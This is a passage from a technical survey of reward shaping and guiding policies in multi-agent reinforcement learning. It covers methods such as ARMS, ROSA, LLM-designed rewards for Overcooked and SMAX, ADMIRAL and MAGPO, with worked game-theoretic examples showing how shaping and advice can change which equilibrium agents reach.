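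The gains under long delays are surprising because the rankings must have been noisy. At a delay of 20 steps, the agent receives no reward in about a fifth of the 16-step segments. When it does receive a reward, part of it is for steps the agent took before the segment began.

### High reward, few goals

The agents in the table collected a lot of reward but hardly ever reached their goals. With 16 independent learners, the whole group reached about one goal every two 256-step episodes. Abboud and Gal found that agents could collect the waypoint reward about half the time by stepping back and forth.

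They attribute this to a feedback loop. Early in training, agents often block one another and repeat a few moves. The reward network then has little data on other moves, so the agents that train on its output keep repeating the same ones.

More exploration weakened the loop by giving the reward network more varied segments. Abboud and Gal raised the exploration coefficient, which sets how strongly training favours varied choices, from 0.023 to 0.35. The 16 learners then reached about 8 goals per episode, and a group of 32 went from fewer than 3 to about 30, still less than one per agent. Eight agents with a centralised critic reached only about one goal per episode at either setting.

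The reward totals are therefore weak evidence that ARMS helped the agents solve the task. Goal counts would be a better test, but Abboud and Gal report them only for ARMS. They also counted collisions on 50 new maps, using the higher exploration coefficient. With 32 independent learners, there were 4.3 collisions per step with ARMS, compared with 7.8 without shaping. This suggests better coordination, although agents that pace back and forth in free space may also collide less.

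### The same ranking with different equilibria

Abboud and Gal also give a theorem for deterministic environments. If a learned reward ranks all of an agent's possible trajectories exactly as the original reward does, then for fixed policies of the other agents, the agent has the same best responses under both rewards. They conclude that the game has the same Nash equilibria under both rewards.

The conclusion fails when agents randomise. In the following game, agent 1 can play A, play B or stay out. It is rewarded for matching agent 2, which is rewarded for avoiding a match.

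| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 10, 0 | 0, 10 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 0, 10 | 10, 0 |
| **Agent 1 stays out** | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |

In the only equilibrium, both agents play A and B equally often. Agent 1 earns 5 on average, which is better than the 1 it would get for staying out. Suppose a learned reward gives agent 1 a score of 9 for staying out and leaves all other rewards unchanged. The ranking of the outcomes is the same, because 9, like 1, lies between 0 and 10. But an even chance of 0 and 10 is still worth 5 on average, so agent 1 now prefers to stay out and the old equilibrium no longer holds. In every equilibrium of the new game, agent 1 always stays out and earns 1 under the original reward, although a best response under that reward would earn it at least 5.

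The proof fails because it assumes that fixing agent 2's policy makes agent 1's environment deterministic, which is true only if agent 2 does not randomise. The theorem therefore protects only equilibria in which no agent randomises, in games with deterministic transitions. Chance in the environment causes the same problem even with one agent, for example when it must choose between a sure reward and a coin toss for 0 or 10. Memarian and colleagues restrict their own theorem to deterministic environments and acknowledge that their experiments did not strictly meet its assumptions.

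In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) considers transformations that convert each player's payoff in each outcome separately. He shows that the only ones that preserve the equilibria of every game multiply all of a player's payoffs by a positive number and add an amount that depends only on what the other players do. Difference rewards in a one-step team game have this form, but changing a payoff of 1 to 9 while leaving payoffs of 0 and 10 unchanged does not.

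The loss in ARMS cannot correct such a change because it uses only which of two segments earned more, not by how much. The agents in the experiments also randomised their actions while learning, and the reward network only approximated the ranking, so the theorem motivates the method but does not guarantee its results.

### A second agent that decides where to add rewards

A learned reward can preserve the equilibria if its form is restricted. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) introduces such a method, called ROSA. One agent, the Controller, performs the task while a second, the Shaper, watches and decides in which states to add shaping rewards and how large to make them. The Shaper's reward is the Controller's total reward plus a bonus when the Controller visits rarely seen states, minus a fixed penalty each time the Shaper switches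 shaping on. The penalty discourages the Shaper from adding rewards where they make little difference.

At each step t with the shaping on, the Shaper chooses a number cₜ, and the Controller receives

Fₜ = cₜ − cₜ₋₁/γ

If γ = 0.9 and the Shaper chooses 0, 2, 3 and 0, the shaping rewards are 0, 2, 0.78 and −3.33. After discounting, they are 0, 1.8, 0.63 and −2.43, which add up to zero. The formula is equivalent to shaping with a time-varying potential equal to the Shaper's previous choice divided by γ. If the Shaper switched off the shaping right after choosing 3, the Controller would keep a discounted total of 2.43. Mguni and colleagues therefore require the Shaper's choice to be zero whenever the shaping switches on or off.

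They prove that the Controller's optimal policy stays the same whatever the Shaper does, and that the two agents' learning converges to a stable point at which the Controller solves the original task. They also prove that after some finite number of updates, the Controller does at least as well as it would have done without the Shaper. This last result gives little information about speed, because the number of updates could be very large, and because the result holds for any two learners that both end up with an optimal policy.

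In a maze with a nearby goal worth 0.5 and a harder one worth 1, the Controller first went to the nearby goal but later switched to the harder one. ROSA also beat the best competing method on two standard benchmarks and roughly matched it on two others. ROSA worked well only when the switching cost was within a certain range, so the designer has to tune that cost for each task.

Although ROSA has two agents, only the Controller acts on the environment, so the convergence proof can rewrite the system as a single-agent problem. *LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) applies the same idea to teams that share a reward. A Generator takes the Shaper's place, and its bonus depends on new combinations of states and joint actions. Mguni and colleagues state that the optimal joint policy stays the same and that the method preserves the convergence properties of the team's learning algorithm.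 But that algorithm may still converge to a poor equilibrium, as it can in the coordination table.

### A separate learned reward for each agent

In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping*, Akella (2025) tested a design in which each agent learns its own shaping reward from local observations. The task was cooperative navigation, which was also used to test SAM, here with three agents and three landmarks. Akella compared this design with ordinary independent learners and with MAPPO, in which the agents share a centralised critic during training. Each method ran for 5,000 episodes of 25 steps with three random seeds.

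| Method | Final reward | Landmarks covered, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent learners | −23.19 | 0.960 |
| Independent learners with learned shaping | −24.20 | 0.888 |
| MAPPO | 1.92 | 0.273 |

Akella concludes that decentralised reward learning cannot overcome the basic difficulties of coordination. The 26-point gap to MAPPO does not support this, because the scores seem to measure different things. The original reward consists of negative distances and collision penalties, so it can never be positive. MAPPO's score of 1.92 must therefore include some of the hand-written bonuses Akella added for covering and approaching landmarks. MAPPO also covered the fewest landmarks, which is hard to reconcile with its having the best score, since the task is to cover them.

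The paper also describes the bonuses inconsistently. In the main text, all three methods receive them, but the table of settings leaves them out for the agents with learned shaping. MAPPO also used a higher learning rate and made more passes over each batch of data.

The comparison between the two kinds of independent learner is more informative. Learned shaping made no detectable difference (p = 0.421), though three seeds could easily miss a moderate effect. Akella does not describe an objective that would tie the learned rewards to the task, which might explain the lack of benefit, so the result counts against this particular design. In ARMS, independent learners did collect more of the original reward when trained with a learned reward, but they all shared one reward network trained on all their experience.

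### Rewards written by language models

A language model can write a reward function as code, train agents with it and revise the code based on the results. The results are usually summary statistics such as average scores, which can show that a reward works badly without showing which behaviour it encourages.

Urgun and Gungor (2026) measured these incentives directly in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*. Their main test was Overcooked, a game in which two chefs make soup. In the Forced Coordination layout, a counter separates the chefs, so one must pass ingredients and dishes to the other. Only a soup with three onions earns the original reward of 20. The game's built-in shaping gives a chef 3 for putting an ingredient in a pot, 3 for picking up a useful dish and 5 for picking up a cooked soup, even a worthless one. Agents trained with these bonuses delivered 407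 soups in 150 test episodes. None earned the original reward, and 386 contained only one onion.

Urgun and Gungor measure an incentive by replaying a recorded situation twice in the simulator. One chef acts in only one of the replays, and the other chef stays still in both. The gap is the difference in the acting chef's training reward between the two replays. A positive gap for picking up a worthless soup means the reward encourages this mistake. The built-in shaping had a gap of 5 for that action and 0 for starting to cook an incomplete recipe.

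The language model GPT-6.1 Sol received these measurements, revised the code and tested its changes in short training runs. The returns below come from one full training run for each reward.

| Reward | Gap for cooking an incomplete recipe | Gap for picking up a worthless soup | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| Penalties for both mistakes | −1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Smaller penalties, shared credit for placing ingredients | −0.5 | 0.01 | 110.7 |
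| Same, with the pickup gap made negative | −0.5 | −0.01 | 111.3 |
| Same, with credit for the supplier when a chef collects a good soup | −0.5 | −0.01 | 128.7 |

Penalising the mistakes stopped the chefs from making bad soup, but they still didn't make good soup. They began to cooperate only after a revision that included shared credit for placing ingredients.

Urgun and Gungor then trained new agents with the selected reward on five fresh seeds, and the average return was 87.2. The return was 37.3 with a reward that the same language model produced using the same tools but without the incentive measurements. It was 65.1 with a method modelled on Eureka, which revises rewards from training statistics, and 65.6 with hand-written bonuses that the chefs shared equally. Results varied widely between seeds, and the 95 per cent interval for the advantage over the hand-written bonuses was −8.8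 to 50.3.

With twice as much training, the selected reward reached 168.0 and the Eureka-style reward 163.1, a difference well within the noise. The selected reward's advantage over the Eureka-style reward may therefore be mainly speed. In a second layout, where each chef can make soup alone, the measurements added little (380.4 with them, 372.1 without).

### Who gets the credit

In another test, Urgun and Gungor changed only which chef received the placement credit. Under the selected reward, the chef who puts an ingredient in the pot gets 4.5 and the supplier gets 1.5. When they gave all 6 to the chef at the pot, the average return fell from about 68 to 0.4. The supplier largely stopped passing ingredients, and useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode. The hand-written bonuses also produced a return of 0.4 when the acting chef received all the credit.

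The supplier could still gain from cooperating, because the chefs split the reward of 20 for every good soup. But early in training the chefs make no good soups, so a supplier without placement credit has no sign that passing ingredients is worthwhile. Doing nothing is an equilibrium of the original game, because the other chef cannot cook without ingredients and the supplier gains nothing by passing them to a chef who never cooks. This suggests that the change in credit affected which equilibrium the chefs reached, though Urgun and Gungor did not test whether it also removed the cooperative one.

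The effect depends on each agent learning from its own reward. If both learned from the team's total, moving credit between them would change nothing. Bahrpeyma warns more generally that shaping individual agents can encourage free-riding or stabilise bad conventions.

### One reward for several tasks

A reward that works in one setting can mislead agents in another. In *GARDEN*, Urgun (2026) had a language model write one reward for a family of related tasks, using three scenarios to develop it. Urgun then froze the reward code and used it to train new agents on scenarios the model had not seen.

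On two new Overcooked layouts, the original reward was 58 and 53 per cent higher than with the built-in shaping. Urgun kept the built-in shaping at full strength throughout training instead of fading it out as usual, so part of the gain may come from a weakened baseline.

The second family was SMAX, a set of simulated battles based on StarCraft. The next table gives win rates over ten seeds.

| Reward | 10 marines against 11 | 10 random units a side |
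|---|---|---|
| Built-in shaping | 27.3% | 74.6% |
| Eureka-style revision | 87.6% | 70.8% |
| Revision from fixed reports | 91.2% | 77.1% |
| GARDEN | 96.1% | 83.6% |

The Eureka-style reward greatly improved results in one battle and made them slightly worse in the other. GARDEN did best in both, but its search used 155 calls to the language model, compared with 18 for each of the other two methods. Urgun ran each search only once, so the ten seeds do not show how much reward quality would vary between searches.

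An early draft of the reward for another battle again shows the effect of individual incentives. Agents trained with it won 22 of 256 battles. After examining recordings and finding missed chances to fire, the language model removed the penalties for individual units' deaths, kept a shared reward for preserving the team, and revised several other terms. Agents trained with the new version won 238 of 256. A unit penalized for its own death has a reason to avoid a fight that the team needs it to join, but the other changes may also have contributed to the improvement.

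### Model judgements as potentials

These language-model rewards need not be potential-based, so a mistake in them can create a new equilibrium. Using the model's scores as potentials avoids this, as Hounwanou and colleagues do for single agents. In Overcooked, a potential that valued holding a worthless soup at 5 would give the chef about 5 for picking it up and subtract about 5 for letting go of it.

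MARS-RA, by Wang and colleagues, applies this approach to teams by using a multimodal model to compare agents' camera images. The model compares each pair of agents twice, with the images in both orders, because the order can affect its answer. MARS-RA then fits contribution scores to all the judgements and converts them into potentials that add up to 1.

Suppose the model ranks agent 1 higher in one order and rates the agents equal in the other. Agent 1 then gets 1.5 points out of 2, so its potential is 0.75 and agent 2's is 0.25. If the judgement reverses at the next step and γ = 0.99, agent 1 receives 0.99 × 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 and agent 2 receives 0.99 × 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.49. Since the potentials always add up to 1, the shaping rewards add up to −0.01 whatever the agents do, except at the end of an episode. The agents learn how they compare, but if both improve equally, neither gets extra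 reward.

Wang and colleagues tested MARS-RA on three tasks with simulated robots that drop out when their batteries run down and return later. Its success rates were 52 per cent for two robots passing through a doorway, 68 per cent for three herding sheep, and 46 per cent for four collecting balls. A variant that also used potentials but had the model score each agent directly learned less steadily and did worse overall. It came close to MARS-RA on the ball task and did about as well in Overcooked, where the objectives are easier to recognise.

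Robots trained with models whose judgements were more accurate succeeded more often, even though the potentials leave the equilibria unchanged. The two largest models agreed with the benchmark's own detailed reward in more than 70 per cent of comparisons, while the smaller ones did so in as few as 43 per cent. Asking a weaker model several times and combining its answers made up some of the difference. Most errors occurred when all the robots faced a wall, so none of the images showed what the team was doing.

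## Guiding policies as advisers and starting points

Agents can draw on a guiding policy while they learn from the original reward. Designers commonly arrange this in four ways:

- They copy the guide's network weights into the agents at the start of training.
- They let the guide play the opening of each episode before the agents take over.
- They have the agents follow the guide's advice on some moves, less often as training goes on.
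- They convert the guide into a potential and use it for shaping.

All four methods are designed to leave the final objective unchanged, unlike a permanent penalty for departing from the guiding policy. With several agents, though, the guiding policy affects their early experience, and this can determine which equilibrium they reach.

### Copying the guide's weights

A copied policy determines where learning starts. In the coordination table with payoffs of 4, 2 and 0, two agents that follow exact policy gradients end at A if both start by playing it more than a third of the time, and at B if both start below a third. Copies of a guide that plays A 40 per cent of the time end up earning 4 each, while copies of one that plays A 30 per cent of the time end up earning 2. Before training, the two pairs earn 1.36 and 1.34 per agent, so the guides' initial scores barely indicate how different the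 results will be.

Many algorithms also need a critic, which estimates values, but a guide supplies only a policy. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) trained a single agent to medium performance, then continued training the same policy with a new, untrained critic. Performance fell because the critic's arbitrary early estimates pushed the policy away from behaviour that already worked. In a group, an agent that forgets in this way also disrupts its partners, whose copied policies may work only if it behaves as it did before.

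In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) saw a similar collapse when they pre-trained a single agent's Q-network on the moves of a guide written by a language model. The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door, put the key down and pick up a box in the next room. They replaced one or two of the guide's skills with random moves. With one faulty skill, the agent's return started high in most cases, fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and a million steps, and recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 by two million.

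They avoided the collapse by transferring only an estimate of each state's value. They trained a network to imitate the guide, estimated each state's value from the returns the imitator earned there, and used that estimate as the initial Q-value of every action in the state. The agent therefore began with no preference among actions, and with most of the single faults it reached a return of about 0.9 within 500,000 steps. Because Wiewiora showed that initial Q-values and shaping potentials are equivalent, the method is close to potential-based shaping with the imitator's values as the potential.

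### Letting the guide play the opening

In jump-start learning, Uchendu and colleagues at first let the guide play all but the last few steps of each episode, which they leave to the learning agent. Each time the two together score above a set threshold, the agent takes over slightly earlier, until it plays the entire episode. In a variant, the takeover point is random in each episode.

The benefit depends on whether the guide reaches the states that the best policy visits. Uchendu and colleagues assume that, at every step, the probability that the best policy is in a given state is at most C times the probability that the guide is there. They compare states by the features that matter for acting. Under this assumption, a simplified version of their method that explores only at the takeover step has a guaranteed upper limit on its shortfall from the optimum, and this limit shrinks in proportion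 to C/√T after T samples. Doubling C therefore requires four times as many samples for the same guarantee. Without a guide, ε-greedy exploration from zero can need a number of samples exponential in the length of the task.

A combination lock with 20 steps and two choices at each step illustrates what the assumption requires. One wrong choice ends the attempt. A guide that chooses correctly 90 per cent of the time opens the lock in only 12 per cent of attempts, but it reaches the last step in 13.5 per cent, so C is about 7.4. For a guide that chooses at random, C is 524,288. A guide that usually fails can therefore still be useful if it regularly reaches the states that matter.

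The theorem is about a single agent. It also applies to a team with a shared reward if one central learner controls every agent, but C grows quickly with the number of agents. If two agents must each reach the last step of such a lock in the same episode, and their guides err independently, C rises from 7.4 to about 55.

When agents learn separately, the guide's opening moves also affect which equilibrium they reach. In the earlier game, agent 1 either stays out for a reward of 3 or enters a room where both agents play the coordination table, with γ = 0.9. A guide that always enters lets the pair practice in the room before agent 1 has to choose its own first move. Agent 1 then learns to enter if they settle on A there and to stay out if they settle on B. A guide that always stays out gives them no practice in the room, and because the best joint policy visits the room, no finite C exists.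 In all these cases the agents receive only the original reward, and each outcome is an equilibrium of the original game.

### Advice that fades: ADMIRAL

*Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning (Extended Abstract)*, by Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues, presents the best-known version of fading advice for stochastic games with any mix of shared and conflicting interests. Its framework, ADMIRAL, has one algorithm for learning with an adviser and another for evaluating the adviser beforehand. During training, each agent sees the state and everyone's actions and rewards. It keeps its own Q-values over joint actions and a copy of the other agents' Q-values, which it uses to predict their moves.

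At each step, the agent follows the adviser with probability ε′, acts at random with probability ε, and otherwise takes the action its Q-values favour. Both probabilities fall during training. Agent j's update is

Qⱼ(s, **a**) ← (1 − α) Qⱼ(s, **a**) + α [ rⱼ + γ Qⱼ(s′, **a′**) ]

where **a** is the joint action just taken and **a′** combines agent j's next action with its predictions of the others' actions. Ordinary Q-learning uses the best next action here. In ADMIRAL, agent j's part of **a′** may itself be the adviser's recommendation, so the advice enters the values as well as the behaviour. If the adviser recommends B to both agents in the room, for instance, the value of entering moves towards 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 while they follow the advice, even if both could earn 4 by playing A.

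The evaluation algorithm runs before this training. It replaces Qⱼ(s′, **a′**) with the value to agent j if every agent follows the adviser in s′. In the room example, entering is worth 3.6 if the adviser recommends A and 1.8 if it recommends B. The designer uses these values to choose the starting ε′, so that agents rely more on a good adviser. Because the calculation assumes that every agent complies, it would rate "hunt stag" at 4 and "hunt hare" at 3 in the stag hunt, although an agent that hunts stag earns nothing if its partner ignores the advice.

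Subramanian and colleagues give a convergence theorem for each algorithm. The evaluator's Q-values end within a bounded distance of the values at a Nash equilibrium. The smaller the bound, the more informative this guarantee is. With rewards between 0 and 4 and γ = 0.9, for example, all values lie between 0 and 40, so a bound of 40 would hold for any adviser. The learning algorithm's Q-values converge to the Nash values themselves, provided its agents never stop exploring and their choices become greedy in the limit. Both theorems also need assumptions related to Hu and Wellman's Nash-Q condition, though Subramanian and colleagues describe theirs as weaker.

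The tests of ADMIRAL used a two-player version of the video game Pommerman, with strong rule-based agents as advisers. Each algorithm trained for 50,000 episodes of up to 800 steps. The trained agents then played 10,000 games against each other without further learning, exploration or advice. ADMIRAL won more games than DQN, which learns without advice, and more than DQfD and CHAT, two single-agent methods that learn from demonstrations. A version of ADMIRAL with a separate actor and critic received more reward during training but did slightly worse in the final games.

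The games without advice show that the agents no longer needed the adviser. They are weaker evidence that advice caused ADMIRAL's advantage, because ADMIRAL also tracks the opponent's actions, while all three rivals treat the opponent as part of the environment. A comparison with a joint-action learner that had no adviser would have separated the effect of advice from the effect of tracking the opponent. Subramanian and colleagues attribute DQfD's weakness partly to its pre-training on recorded games, since an agent cannot know in advance which opponents it will face. In *Learning from Multiple Independent Advisors in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, they turn to agents with several advisers at once.

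### Why the influence can outlast the advice

Subramanian and colleagues point out that after some finite time, the adviser no longer influences their agents' training. This is true of how the agents choose actions, but by then they have adapted to each other using experience that the advice produced.

In the coordination table, two independent Q-learners whose values start at 0 settle on B if both happen to play it first, as an earlier example showed. An adviser that recommends B in the first round has the same effect. Each agent's own values then favour B, so the agents keep earning 2 each instead of 4, whether the designer withdraws the advice after one round or after a thousand.

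Exploration may move the agents from B to A, depending on the learning rate α. If each agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time, its partner plays A in 5 per cent of rounds, so A yields an average of 0.2 and B yields 1.9. The agents can switch to A only after both try it in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds. With α = 0.5, one such round raises an entry of 0 for A to 2, which is enough to overtake B. With α = 0.1, it raises the entry only to 0.4, and trying A while the partner plays B usually lowers it again before the next joint attempt.

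Joint-action learners such as ADMIRAL's avoid part of the problem because they keep a separate value for each pair of actions. With enough exploration, they learn that both playing A is worth 4. However, accurate values do not determine what an agent expects its partner to do, and an agent that expects its partner to play B still does best by playing B.

A convergence theorem rules out a lasting influence from the adviser only if learning reaches the same limit regardless of the agents' early experience. A single Q-learner in a stationary environment does so as long as it keeps trying every action in every state. Minimax-Q also reaches the same limit in two-player zero-sum games, at least for its values. Nash-Q does so under the version of its convergence condition that requires every stage game to have an outcome that all agents prefer. In the coordination table, Nash-Q agents would use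 the outcome worth 4 in their updates even if the adviser had recommended B.

Other theorems, such as those for independent policy gradients in Markov potential games and for the decentralised Q-learners in weakly acyclic games, guarantee only that learning ends at some equilibrium. Bad advice can lead such agents to a poor equilibrium without contradicting the theorem. For ADMIRAL, whether advice can affect the final values depends on whether the game and the update rule allow only one set of Nash values. The room game has two, one worth 3.6 to agent 1 at the start and one worth 3, so advice could still affect which set the agents reach even if they are certain to converge to Nash values.

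All these results also describe the limit of infinite training. In the Pommerman test, the probability of following the adviser approached zero only at the end of the 50,000 episodes, so the agents had little time to correct any bad habits without it. ADMIRAL's Q-learner also trains on stored experience, so steps taken on the adviser's recommendation can still affect its updates after the agent stops following the adviser.

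### Weak guides and when to stop listening

Subramanian and colleagues report that ADMIRAL is robust to poor advice. More detailed recent evidence comes from single-agent studies, where the agent does not also have to undo a partner's habits.

In Kadkol and Wong's key-and-box task, the agent followed the guide on half of its exploratory moves. The guide's share of all moves fell from 25 to 2.5 per cent during the first fifth of training and then stayed there. These runs used the initialisation that favoured no action, and unaided agents earned almost no reward.

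The results depended heavily on which skill the guide lacked. When the guide made random moves instead of picking up the key or opening the door, its return fell only slightly, to about 0.88, and the agent quickly reached 0.9. When the guide could not find the box, it earned only about 0.2, and the agent took until near the end of training to do about as well as in the other cases. When the guide could neither walk to the door nor find the box, the agent's return levelled off at around 0.6. In a separate test that used the guide's moves for pre-training, an agent with a hand-written guide that could not put the subtasks in order reached only about 0.1.

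A fixed schedule cannot respond to such differences. Affinita, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, therefore let a single agent learn how much control to give its guide. They divide each episode into blocks of several steps, and the guide controls each block with probability λ. The algorithm raises λ if the guide's blocks bring a higher return than the learner's, and lowers it if they bring a lower one. Switching control only between blocks makes this comparison less noisy than switching at every step would.

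Affinita and colleagues also add a small penalty for using the guide. Without it, λ would stop changing once the learner matched the guide, and the learner might never act alone. Across 34 tasks, the method needed fewer samples to learn than guided and unguided alternatives. The guide's share of control fell to zero, and the learner took over sooner when the guide was weaker.

The same rule could fail in a game, because the return from following the guide depends on whether the partner follows its guide too. Suppose that in the coordination table both guides play B and both learners have come to prefer A. If the partner's guide acts with probability λ, agent 1 earns 2λ by following its own guide and 4(1 − λ) by acting for itself. At λ = 0.8, these returns are 1.6 and 0.8, so without a penalty for using the guide, both agents would give their guides more control, even though each would earn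 4 if both acted for themselves. Each agent benefits from relying less on its guide only when λ is below 2/3. A penalty raises this threshold but does not necessarily remove it.

### Turning a policy into a potential

In *Policy Transfer using Reward Shaping*, Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) use an old policy to influence a single agent's reward instead of its actions. They define a bonus equal to the probability that the old policy would choose the agent's action, which is 1 or 0 if that policy is deterministic. They then convert this bonus into a changing potential using the method of Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015).

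In an experiment by Brys and colleagues, an agent first learned to drive an underpowered car out of a valley by rocking back and forth. They then transferred its policy to a harder version with slopes in two directions. They compared using the old policy as a shaping potential with probabilistic policy reuse, in which the agent at first always follows the old policy and then does so 1 per cent less often after each episode. They averaged the results over 100 trials.

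| Old policy | Following it with fading probability | Using it as a potential |
|---|---|---|
| Transferred after 25 episodes, still poor | Worse than learning without help | Faster than learning without help |
| Transferred after 100 episodes, nearly optimal | Strong start, then a decline before recovery | No immediate jump, but faster learning |

When the agent used policy reuse and reward shaping together, it started as well as with policy reuse alone and declined less afterwards. The comparison puts policy reuse at somewhat of a disadvantage, because the old policy covered only one direction of slope. At each step, the agent had to pick at random which direction to use it for, while the shaping potential could combine the recommendations for both directions.

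Brys and colleagues assumed that the potential-based form guaranteed that the task stayed the same. Behboudian and colleagues' later correction removes that guarantee, because the method ends up adding the imitation bonus itself to the reward. In the car task, every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so a bonus of 1 brings the reward for each recommended step to 0. A trip of 200 steps that follows the old policy throughout scores 0, while one of 100 steps that departs from it 20 times scores −20. Under the original reward, the shorter trip would score 100 points higher.

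Agents learned faster in the experiments, but this does not show that shaping left the final objective unchanged. Brys and colleagues also tried using the old policy's action probabilities directly as a fixed potential, which did worse. Moving from one recommended action to another then earns almost no shaping reward, because both have the same high potential. For agents in a game, a safer choice is a potential that depends only on the state, such as the returns the guide earns from that state. PIES is another safer choice because it gradually removes the learned potential from the agent's choices.

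### Pre-training without a task

Agents can also produce their own starting policy by exploring before they receive any reward. In *Towards Principled Multi-Agent Task Agnostic Exploration*, Zamboni, Mutti and Restelli (2025) asked which objective a group should pursue in this phase. They measure exploration by entropy, which is higher when visits are spread more evenly over the states. A group can maximise the entropy of its joint states, or each agent can maximise the entropy of its own states. The mixture objective instead maximises the entropy of all the agents' visits pooled together.

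With two agents and two rooms, the three objectives give these scores in bits:

| Behaviour | Joint | Each agent's own | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent stays in each room | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both move together, half the time in each room | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each is in either room half the time, independently | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Only the mixture objective gives its highest score to agents that divide the rooms between them. When an episode is too short for one agent to visit both rooms, the agents can reach that score only by dividing the rooms.

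Zamboni and colleagues tested the objectives with two agents in a task with two rooms and a door that stays open only while an agent stands on a switch. The agents later had to reach a target in the hardest position and were rewarded only for success. In episodes of 150 steps, agents with mixture pre-training learned faster than agents that started with random moves, while joint pre-training made little difference. In episodes of 50 steps, mixture pre-training also led to better final performance. Pre-training each agent on its own entropy was harmful. Those agents had specialised in the area they could reach without cooperating, and their policies had become almost deterministic, which limited further exploration.

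The joint objective has too many states to cover. If each of two agents can be in 100 places, the pair has 10,000 joint states, and a 50-step episode visits at most 50 of them. Zamboni and colleagues also bound how much the exploration score in a few episodes can differ from its long-run value. For these two agents, the bound is about 14 times larger for the joint objective than for the mixture.

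In a second test, two agents each controlled one joint of a robot arm. Pre-training with either the joint or the mixture objective let them reach targets, without further training, about as well as ordinary learners did after 20,000 samples. Results with the joint objective varied so much that the worst were no better than a random start. Each learning curve comes from only four runs. The curves measure rewards, so they do not show whether pre-training changed which equilibrium the agents reached.

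DeepMind's AlphaStar, an older and much larger system, started from a policy that imitated human games and reached Grandmaster level in the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019. Its training also penalised departures from that policy, so its final strength alone does not show how much the starting point contributed.

### A guide that learns with the agents

All the guides so far existed before the agents began learning the task. In *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization*, Li, Xie and Lu (2025) train the guide and the agents at the same time, using a method called MAGPO for fully cooperative teams. The guide controls all agents during training and chooses their actions one after another, so each choice can take the earlier ones into account. The agents must later act independently.

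This difference can make a perfect guide impossible to imitate. Li and colleagues give the example of three agents that must choose numbers adding up to 10. A guide picks 3 or 4 at random for the first agent, always 3 for the second, and whatever number completes the total for the third, so it always succeeds. If the agents copy their own parts independently, the first and third each choose 3 or 4 at random, and the total is right only half the time. They could successfully imitate a guide that always chose 4, 3 and 3.

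MAGPO keeps the guide close to what the agents can do by repeating four steps:

1. The guide plays the game and collects experience.
2. The algorithm improves the guide, with a penalty on large changes.
3. Each agent moves its own policy as close as possible to the improved guide.
4. The algorithm resets the guide to the agents' new joint policy.

Li and colleagues prove that the agents' expected return does not fall from one round to the next. The theorem covers cooperative games in which every agent sees the full state and the algorithm computes each update exactly from tables. Their practical version uses neural networks, and its agents see only part of the state, so the proof does not cover it. Across 43 tasks in six environments, this version consistently outperformed strong methods that also train centrally and act independently, and it matched or beat methods that keep central control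 throughout.

Steady improvement does not ensure that the team reaches the best equilibrium. Suppose each agent in the coordination table plays A 10 per cent of the time, which earns them 1.66 on average. With a step size of 0.1, one exact round of MAGPO lowers this probability to about 8.7 per cent and raises the return to 1.70. The return keeps rising as the agents approach B, where they earn 2 each. With a step size of 3, the exact update would take them close to A instead.

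The reset in the fourth step prevents the guide from holding the agents near a fixed, poor policy. It also means the guide brings in no outside knowledge. A designer with a useful script would have to supply it another way, such as by copying it into the agents' starting policies. The choice of script could then determine which equilibrium the steady improvement leads to.

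## Penalties for departing from a guiding policy

A penalty for departing from a guiding policy can make agents settle when they would otherwise circle an equilibrium. But a penalty that stays in force changes the game, so the point where the agents settle is usually not an equilibrium of the original game. Advice that fades out leaves the agents with their original rewards.

### The cost of settling

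Suppose one agent chooses a number x to minimize the product xy, while another chooses y to maximize it. The only equilibrium is x = 0, y = 0. If both agents follow their gradients, x changes at the rate −y and y at the rate x, so (x, y) circles (0, 0) without getting closer.

Now give the first agent a guide that recommends x = 1, which is wrong, and the second a guide that recommends y = 0, which is right. The first agent minimises xy + (ρ/2)(x − 1)², and the second maximises xy − (ρ/2)y². The rates of change become

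−y − ρ(x − 1) for x, and x − ρy for y

Both are zero at

x = ρ²/(1 + ρ²) and y = ρ/(1 + ρ²)

The distance to this resting point shrinks in proportion to e^(−ρt), where t is the number of steps times a very small step size. The table's last column gives the total the two agents could gain under the original reward by switching to best responses, if both numbers must lie between −1 and 1.

| ρ | x | y | Time to halve the distance to the resting point | Total gain from switching |
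|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 6.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.990 | 0.099 | 0.069 | 1.09 |

A stronger penalty makes the agents converge sooner but further from the equilibrium. The second agent ends above 0 although its guide is correct, because it responds to the first agent's error. The total gain from switching is 1 at the guides' recommendation, (1, 0). By this measure, learning improves on the guides only if ρ is below 1.

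Even a wrong guide stabilises learning, because its position affects where the agents stop but not how strongly the penalty damps their movement. If two runs have the same guides but different starting points, the guides' positions cancel when one run is subtracted from the other, and the gap between the runs shrinks at the rate ρ. Moving the first guide to x = 5 would put the resting point five times as far from (0, 0), but the agents would reach it just as fast.

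With steps of finite size, the penalty must also outweigh the outward drift that each step causes. In this game, that requires a step size below 2ρ/(1 + ρ²). At a step size of 0.05, the penalty is too weak if ρ is below about 0.025.

### Guided policy search

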